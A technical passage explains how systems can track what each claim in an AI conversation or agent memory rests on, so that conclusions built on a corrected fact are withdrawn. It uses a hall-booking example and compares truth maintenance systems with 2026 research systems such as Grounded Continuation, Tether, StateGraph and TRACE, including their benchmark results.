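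An invented example shows how much damage wrong labels do. Out of 100 claims, 40 have passed a check and are right 95% of the time, and the other 60 are right 70% of the time. The model marks 36 of the checked claims as verified, but also 18 of the unchecked ones. The share of "verified" claims that are right is

(36 × 0.95 + 18 × 0.70) ÷ 54 ≈ 87%

That is better than the 80% for all 100 claims, so the labels are still informative. But a reader who takes "verified" literally expects 5% of these claims to be wrong, when 13% are. If software cut the false labels from 18 to 3, about 93% of the remaining "verified" claims would be right.

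A system can restrict who assigns each label. The model can mark its own claims as recalled, inferred or uncertain, since a mistake in that direction usually causes nothing worse than an unnecessary check. Only software that finds a matching tool call, or a separate checker that has read the result, can mark a claim as verified. All other claims stay unverified. He and Yu's rule against promoting recalled claims and the checks in TRACER both apply this principle.

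Some labels will still be wrong, because a checker can misread a page too. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that a supervisor who sees only a model's text, and has limited capacity to check it, cannot reliably tell a grounded claim from a confident invention. It proposes that models also output their uncertainty about each token. These values could help decide which claims to check first, but Chakrabarti found that uncertainty rises only briefly at the start of a fabrication, and it can be low when a model repeats a mistake learned in training.

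## Recording what each claim rests on

Status labels can mark the 400 as contradicted at turn 9 of the hall example, but they don't withdraw the £12,000 budget. To do that, software needs a record that the budget came from the 400.

### Justifications and assumptions

Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each conclusion with its justifications, the sets of claims it follows from. When a claim fails, the program checks every conclusion that rested on it and withdraws only those with no other justification that still holds.

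Suppose the local council requires two fire wardens at any event for more than 300 people, and the model has concluded from the capacity of 400 that this event needs two. If the capacity is corrected to 340, the event still needs two wardens, but the justification is now the 340. The program should therefore keep the wardens and withdraw the £12,000, which depended on the 400. Justifications can't be circular, so the program can't restore the 400 by dividing £12,000 by £30.

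Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores the sets of assumptions under which each conclusion holds. An assumption is a claim that the program accepts without deriving from others. If meals cost £30, catering costs £12,000 if the hall seats 400 and £10,200 if it seats 340. The event needs two wardens in both cases. The program can keep both capacities as possibilities, which would help if nobody yet knew whether the venue's page was up to date.

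Harman thought that recording the justifications for each claim was too burdensome for people. It is easy for a program that receives them as input, as Doyle's and de Kleer's programs did. In a conversation, the justifications first have to be found in ordinary prose.

### Turning a conversation into a map

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between a language model, called the Interpreter, and a conventional program, called the engine. The Interpreter translates each message into one or more of eight operations. The engine applies these operations to a dependency map, which records each claim, who made it, whether it still stands and what it rests on.

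| Operation | Effect on the map | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds a claim that rests on nothing else | "The page lists 340 seats" |
| Hypothesize | Adds a claim and the records it rests on | "Then catering should cost £12,000" |
| Support | Adds a record to those a claim rests on | "The caterer confirmed £30 a head" |
| Undermine | Weakens a claim | "That room looks small for 400" |
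| Revise | Abandons a claim | "It's 340, not 400" |
| Expand awareness | Adds a possibility nobody had considered | "Capacity depends on the layout" |
| Resolve | Marks a claim as settled | "Agreed, we'll plan for 340" |
| Question | Adds an open question | "How many people does it seat?" |

Active and settled claims are in good standing, while weakened and abandoned ones are not. No operation restores a claim that has lost good standing. If someone makes the claim again, it enters the map as a new record with its own support.

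The engine can then check a proposed reply before it goes out. Let S be the set of records in good standing. Let Dep*(c) contain the record of the claim that reply c makes, the records it rests on, the records those rest on, and so on to the end of every chain. The reply is a grounded continuation if

Dep*(c) ⊆ S

In other words, every record behind the reply must still be in good standing. A reply that matches no record also fails.

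The affected set answers the opposite question: which claims would lose support if record β failed? The engine finds it in rounds:

X₀ = the records that rest directly on β

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ and the records that rest directly on anything in Xₖ

The engine stops when a round adds nothing new. Both searches follow stored links, so they need no further calls to a language model.

### Withdrawing the 400

Suppose the hall conversation contains three more conclusions, and at turn 9 the user pastes the venue's page with the comment "so it's 340, not 400". The Interpreter records an observation of 340 and a revision that abandons the 400. The council's rule is also on record and in good standing. The map then looks like this.

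| Claim | Turn | Rests on | Would a reply that repeats it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hall seats 400 | 2 | Nothing recorded | No |
| Meals cost £30 a head | 5 | Nothing recorded | Yes |
| Catering costs £12,000 | 5 | 400 seats, £30 a head | No |
| The 25% deposit is £3,000 | 6 | £12,000 | No |
| The event needs two wardens | 7 | 400 seats, the council's rule | No |
| Meals for ten crew cost £300 | 8 | £30 a head | Yes |
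| The hall seats 340 | 9 | Nothing recorded | Yes |

The affected set of the 400 grows as follows:

X₀ = {£12,000, two wardens}

X₁ = {£12,000, two wardens, £3,000}

Nothing else rests on these, so the search ends. The crew's meals survive because they depend only on the price.

If the model now proposes a reply giving the catering cost as £12,000, the engine follows the links from that total to the 400 and the £30. The 400 is no longer valid, so the reply fails the check. The £12,000 is still marked as active in the map because neither search changes any labels, so a system that checked only the label on each claim would accept the old total.

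One weakness of the definition is that the conclusion about the two wardens fails even though it is still right. The definition requires every recorded support to stand, whereas Doyle's system needed only one complete justification. Adding the 340 as further support wouldn't help, because the 400 would stay on the list. The Interpreter would have to record the conclusion again, resting on the 340 and the council's rule. Likewise, a reply with the correct total of £10,200 fails until the Interpreter records that total and links it to the 340 and the £30.

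The user's comment at turn 9 also matters, because the system's general rules count a new value as a further observation unless it explicitly contradicts the old one. If the user had pasted the page without comment, the map could have kept both capacities as valid, and the £12,000 would have passed.

### What the tests measured

In one test, He and colleagues asked five models about the current facts in long numbered lists from MemoryAgentBench, where later facts had replaced 35–40% of the earlier ones. On questions that needed one fact, accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.95 with ordinary retrieval, which searches the list for relevant text, and from 0.94 to 0.98 with the dependency map. On questions that needed several facts, the map raised accuracy from 0.04–0.13 to 0.64–0.74.

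A control condition shows where these gains came from. The figures below are for GPT-4o mini.

| Facts given to the model | One fact needed | Several facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search results from all facts | 0.708 | 0.065 |
| Search results from current facts only | 0.980 | 0.228 |
| Current facts found by following links | 0.970 | 0.715 |

On the simpler questions, leaving out replaced facts accounted for the entire gain. On the harder ones, most of the gain came from links between subjects and objects, such as from a person to a city and from that city to its country, rather than links from premises to conclusions. The test is therefore good evidence for replacing 400 with 340, but little evidence for withdrawing the £12,000.

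ReviseQA comes closer, because it has a model judge the same conclusion again after each of seven changes to the facts. GPT-4o got both of the first two judgments right in 47.6% of scenarios when it read the full text, 50.8% with retrieval and 62.8% with the map. It got all seven right in 16.1%, 24.2% and 34.8% of scenarios respectively, so even with the map it made at least one mistake in most of them.

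The benefit was smaller in BEAM, a set of long conversations on open-ended subjects. When the conversation had revised something relevant to the question, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When nothing relevant had changed, the scores were 0.347 and 0.353.

ReviseQA and the list of facts come with updates in structured form. To test the Interpreter, the researchers had GPT-4o extract the updates from the raw text instead. This changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points at the two reported levels of ReviseQA, and by at most 1.5 points on the shorter lists of facts.

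Those texts are much easier to interpret than ordinary talk. In a scripted 13-turn conversation between engineers looking for a fault, GPT-4o, given definitions of the operations, identified exactly the right ones in 40% of turns. Showing it the current state of the map as well raised this to 52%. A missed revision would do the most harm at the four turns where the engineers' understanding changed most. At those turns, GPT-4o was exactly right 10% of the time without the map's state and 50% with it.

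### What the guarantee covers

He and colleagues prove that the claims affected by a failed claim are exactly those with a recorded path to it. Given the correct links, the engine found the right set in all 64 test scenarios, while looking only one step ahead found it in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read just the relevant chain, and 61 when it had to find the chain in 51,000 tokens of records. Once the links are recorded correctly, following them is the easier part of the task.

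The proof doesn't cover the Interpreter. If the Interpreter failed to record that the £12,000 rests on the 400, the engine would find no connection and approve the old total. The check also assumes that software has matched the proposed reply to the right record.

Even with a perfect map, a "grounded" claim is supported by the conversation but may still be false. At turn 5, the £12,000 would have passed because the model's unsupported 400 was recorded as an observation and nobody had challenged it. One list of facts from MemoryAgentBench gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, a city in Italy. Newer facts replace older ones in this test, so the map accepts Grosseto and rejects New Delhi.

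### Finding the links

Yiqi Wang is the first author of papers on three other systems, PACMI, Tether and StateGraph. The systems differ in how they find links and in how they treat a conclusion that a second reason supports. In each paper, the researchers test their system on a benchmark they built themselves.

In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have annotators supply the links between memories. Each of their 100 cases contains the same chain, in which one memory supports a second and a third uses the second. When new evidence replaces the first memory, PACMI marks it as superseded, the second as needing verification and the third as useful only for questions about the past. PACMI missed no affected memories and withdrew none needlessly, but the researchers say that these perfect scores follow from the design. The right answer depended only on a memory's place in the chain, which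 PACMI received as input. The cases also included no second reason to keep any memory in the chain.

PACMI keeps old claims but changes their status, and it answered every question about the past correctly. A method that had a model rewrite old memories answered only 42% of those questions correctly. In the hall example, deleting the figure of 400 would make it hard to explain to a caterer why the first order was for 400 meals.

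In Tether, the model that writes the memories also supplies the links. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, point out that a model can usually see a conclusion's premises when it reaches the conclusion, but they may be far back in the history when one of them fails. In their example, an assistant verifies a software library that uses an AI model signed with a security key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key's owner has revoked it. When the user then asks to publish the library, the assistant finds a memory that the library passed verification, but neither the request nor the memory mentions the key.

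Tether records which components each verdict depends on. Whenever the assistant consults its memory, software follows those links through the entire store and marks any verdict with a failed component as unsettled. The assistant then has to verify the library again. Every component must pass for the library to pass, so the system doesn't need to handle alternative support. That suits software verification, but it would be wrong in the case of the two wardens.

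Tether withdrew all but 35 (0.5%) of 6,838 outdated verdicts. It also withdrew 9.6% of the sound verdicts, always because the store mentioned a newer version of some component. The assistant published 0.3% of the objects whose failure lay in something they depended on when it used Tether, compared with 62% when it had no links. Without links, it still published 25% when the window was big enough for both it and the memory writer to see the whole store.

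These results depend on users stating each relationship in the same session as the verdict. When users stated the relationships in an earlier session, Tether recorded 84% of the links and the assistant published 9.4% of such failing objects. When they stated them in a later session, Tether recorded 66% of the links and the assistant published 22.1% of these objects. Across all these arrangements, the assistant published 1 of the 370 failing objects with a complete chain and 40 of the 81 with a missing link.

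### Asking whether a conclusion would survive

StateGraph, described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), looks for links that nobody has stated. It first collects pairs of claims that might be connected, using clues such as a shared subject, a tool call that used one claim to produce another, or the word "because". A language model then answers a counterfactual question about each pair. For the hall, the question would be whether the £12,000 would still hold if the capacity of 400 were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same.

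If the answer is no, the link is strict. If the first claim only contributed to the second, the link is weak, and if it made no difference, the system drops the link. When a premise later fails, StateGraph checks for current, independent support before it withdraws a strictly dependent claim. It would therefore keep the two wardens, because the 340 supports them independently. A claim with only a weak link to the failed premise becomes uncertain unless other support remains.

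In one test case, the history contained a parcel's delivery address, a courier label printed from it, a Thursday delivery estimate based on the label's route, and an unsent email giving that estimate. When the user corrected the address, StateGraph withdrew the label, the estimate and the email, but kept an unrelated note about a gift message.

Across 50 such cases, StateGraph missed 10.8% of the claims it should have withdrawn and needlessly withdrew 5.2% of those it should have kept. A model that only read the full history missed 33.8% and needlessly withdrew 12.1%. StateGraph's search for possible links found only 62.5% of the annotated ones, but a missing link causes an error only if it changes a claim's status.

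Without the check for alternative support, needless withdrawals rose to 21.0%. This increase is surprisingly large, since only four cases were labelled as having alternative support. The researchers ran no significance tests and no longer knew how many runs their averages included, so the exact rates are uncertain. The same language model proposed the links, tested them and looked for other support, so one misunderstanding could affect all three steps.

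| System | Source of links | Effect of a second reason | Missed withdrawals | Needless withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | Annotators | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Tether | Model, when it records a verdict | None | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| StateGraph | Model, from the history | Can keep the claim | 10.8% | 5.2% |

The rates can't be used to rank the systems, because their tasks differed. PACMI received perfect links and Tether's users stated the links outright, while StateGraph had to infer many of its own.

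### When no update names the claim

The venue's page makes the £12,000 figure wrong without mentioning that figure. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit invalidation. It happens when a later event changes a premise that a claim depends on, without a direct statement that the claim is false. For example, a train recommendation becomes useless when the destination changes. Explicit invalidation comes with a direct sign, such as a cancellation or a replacement.

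TRACE looks for implicit invalidation when an agent returns to a task that its teammates have continued. The first step scans the events the agent missed and flags any that might have changed a premise. The second step checks, for each suspected pair of event and old claim, whether the event rules out the agent's planned use of the claim. This search doesn't require the agent to have recorded every link when it first reached its conclusions.

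The researchers tested TRACE on cases of implicit invalidation from a benchmark called STALE. With a Qwen model, its overall accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 30.0% for the best alternative. The corresponding figures were 88.8% and 70.3% with a Gemini model, and 54.4% and 26.9% with a DeepSeek model. Removing the search for implicit invalidation lowered the Qwen result by 25.8 percentage points. On another benchmark, where updates explicitly replaced old information, TRACE did not consistently improve results.

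TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem, a system that revises its memory whenever new information arrives, scored 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9% but used four times as many tokens as TRACE. TRACE's accuracy also fell from 73.3% after the agent's shortest absences to 43.3% after the longest, while its token use roughly doubled.

### Keeping records or checking again

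Instead of keeping a dependency record, the model can look things up again. At turn 12, it can easily reread the venue's page and multiply 340 by £30. Rereading doesn't show which earlier conclusions used the 400, but in a short chat the model can redo every sum it needs. A dependency record becomes more useful when there are many conclusions or when each check is slow and expensive, as with a security scan or a laboratory test.

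Wang and colleagues report that, over 720 requests, an assistant using Tether made about 1,090 fewer checks than one that checked everything, but it published 15 failing objects. Tether therefore saved 72 checks per failure, so if one failure is worse than running 72 more checks, checking everything is the better choice. On the dataset where users sometimes stated relationships in separate sessions, Tether saved about nine checks or fewer per failure. The researchers advise verifying everything when an agent's links are incomplete and even one failure is unacceptable.

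Missing links do more damage in long chains. If each link has an independent chance p of being missing, the chance that a chain of d links is broken is

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

If 10% of links are missing, the chance that a chain is broken is 10% for one link and 27% for three. A cruder approach avoids this problem by treating every old verdict as unsettled after any failure. It was as safe as Tether in the main test but needed 32% more checks. In the hall example, it would mean recalculating everything after turn 9, including the crew's meals.

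Building the record also uses tokens. In *Grounded Continuation*, the Interpreter used 96,600 tokens to build the map for the shortest list of facts, which was about 6,000 tokens long. Compared with rereading the whole list for each question, the map saved enough tokens to make up for this after about 16 questions. For a user who asks only one question about ticket prices, rereading the list would use fewer tokens.

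A recorded justification can itself go out of date. Suppose the caterer offers at turn 10 to serve up to 400 guests for a fixed £12,000. The total is now correct and rests on that offer. If software keeps the old link to the 400 and requires every support to hold, it will keep rejecting the correct total. Tether has a similar problem with newer versions. As long as the newer version of a component is on record, the assistant has to recheck a library each time it relies on the verdict, even after the library has passed a fresh check.

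In an ordinary chat, the model may only need to write "400 seats × £30 = £12,000" wherever it uses the total, so a later reader can see which number to replace. Wang and colleagues tested something similar. They showed the assistant the records behind each verdict and left the reasoning to it. The assistant published 2.6% of the objects with a failed component, compared with 0.3% when software withdrew the verdicts and 62% when there were no links.
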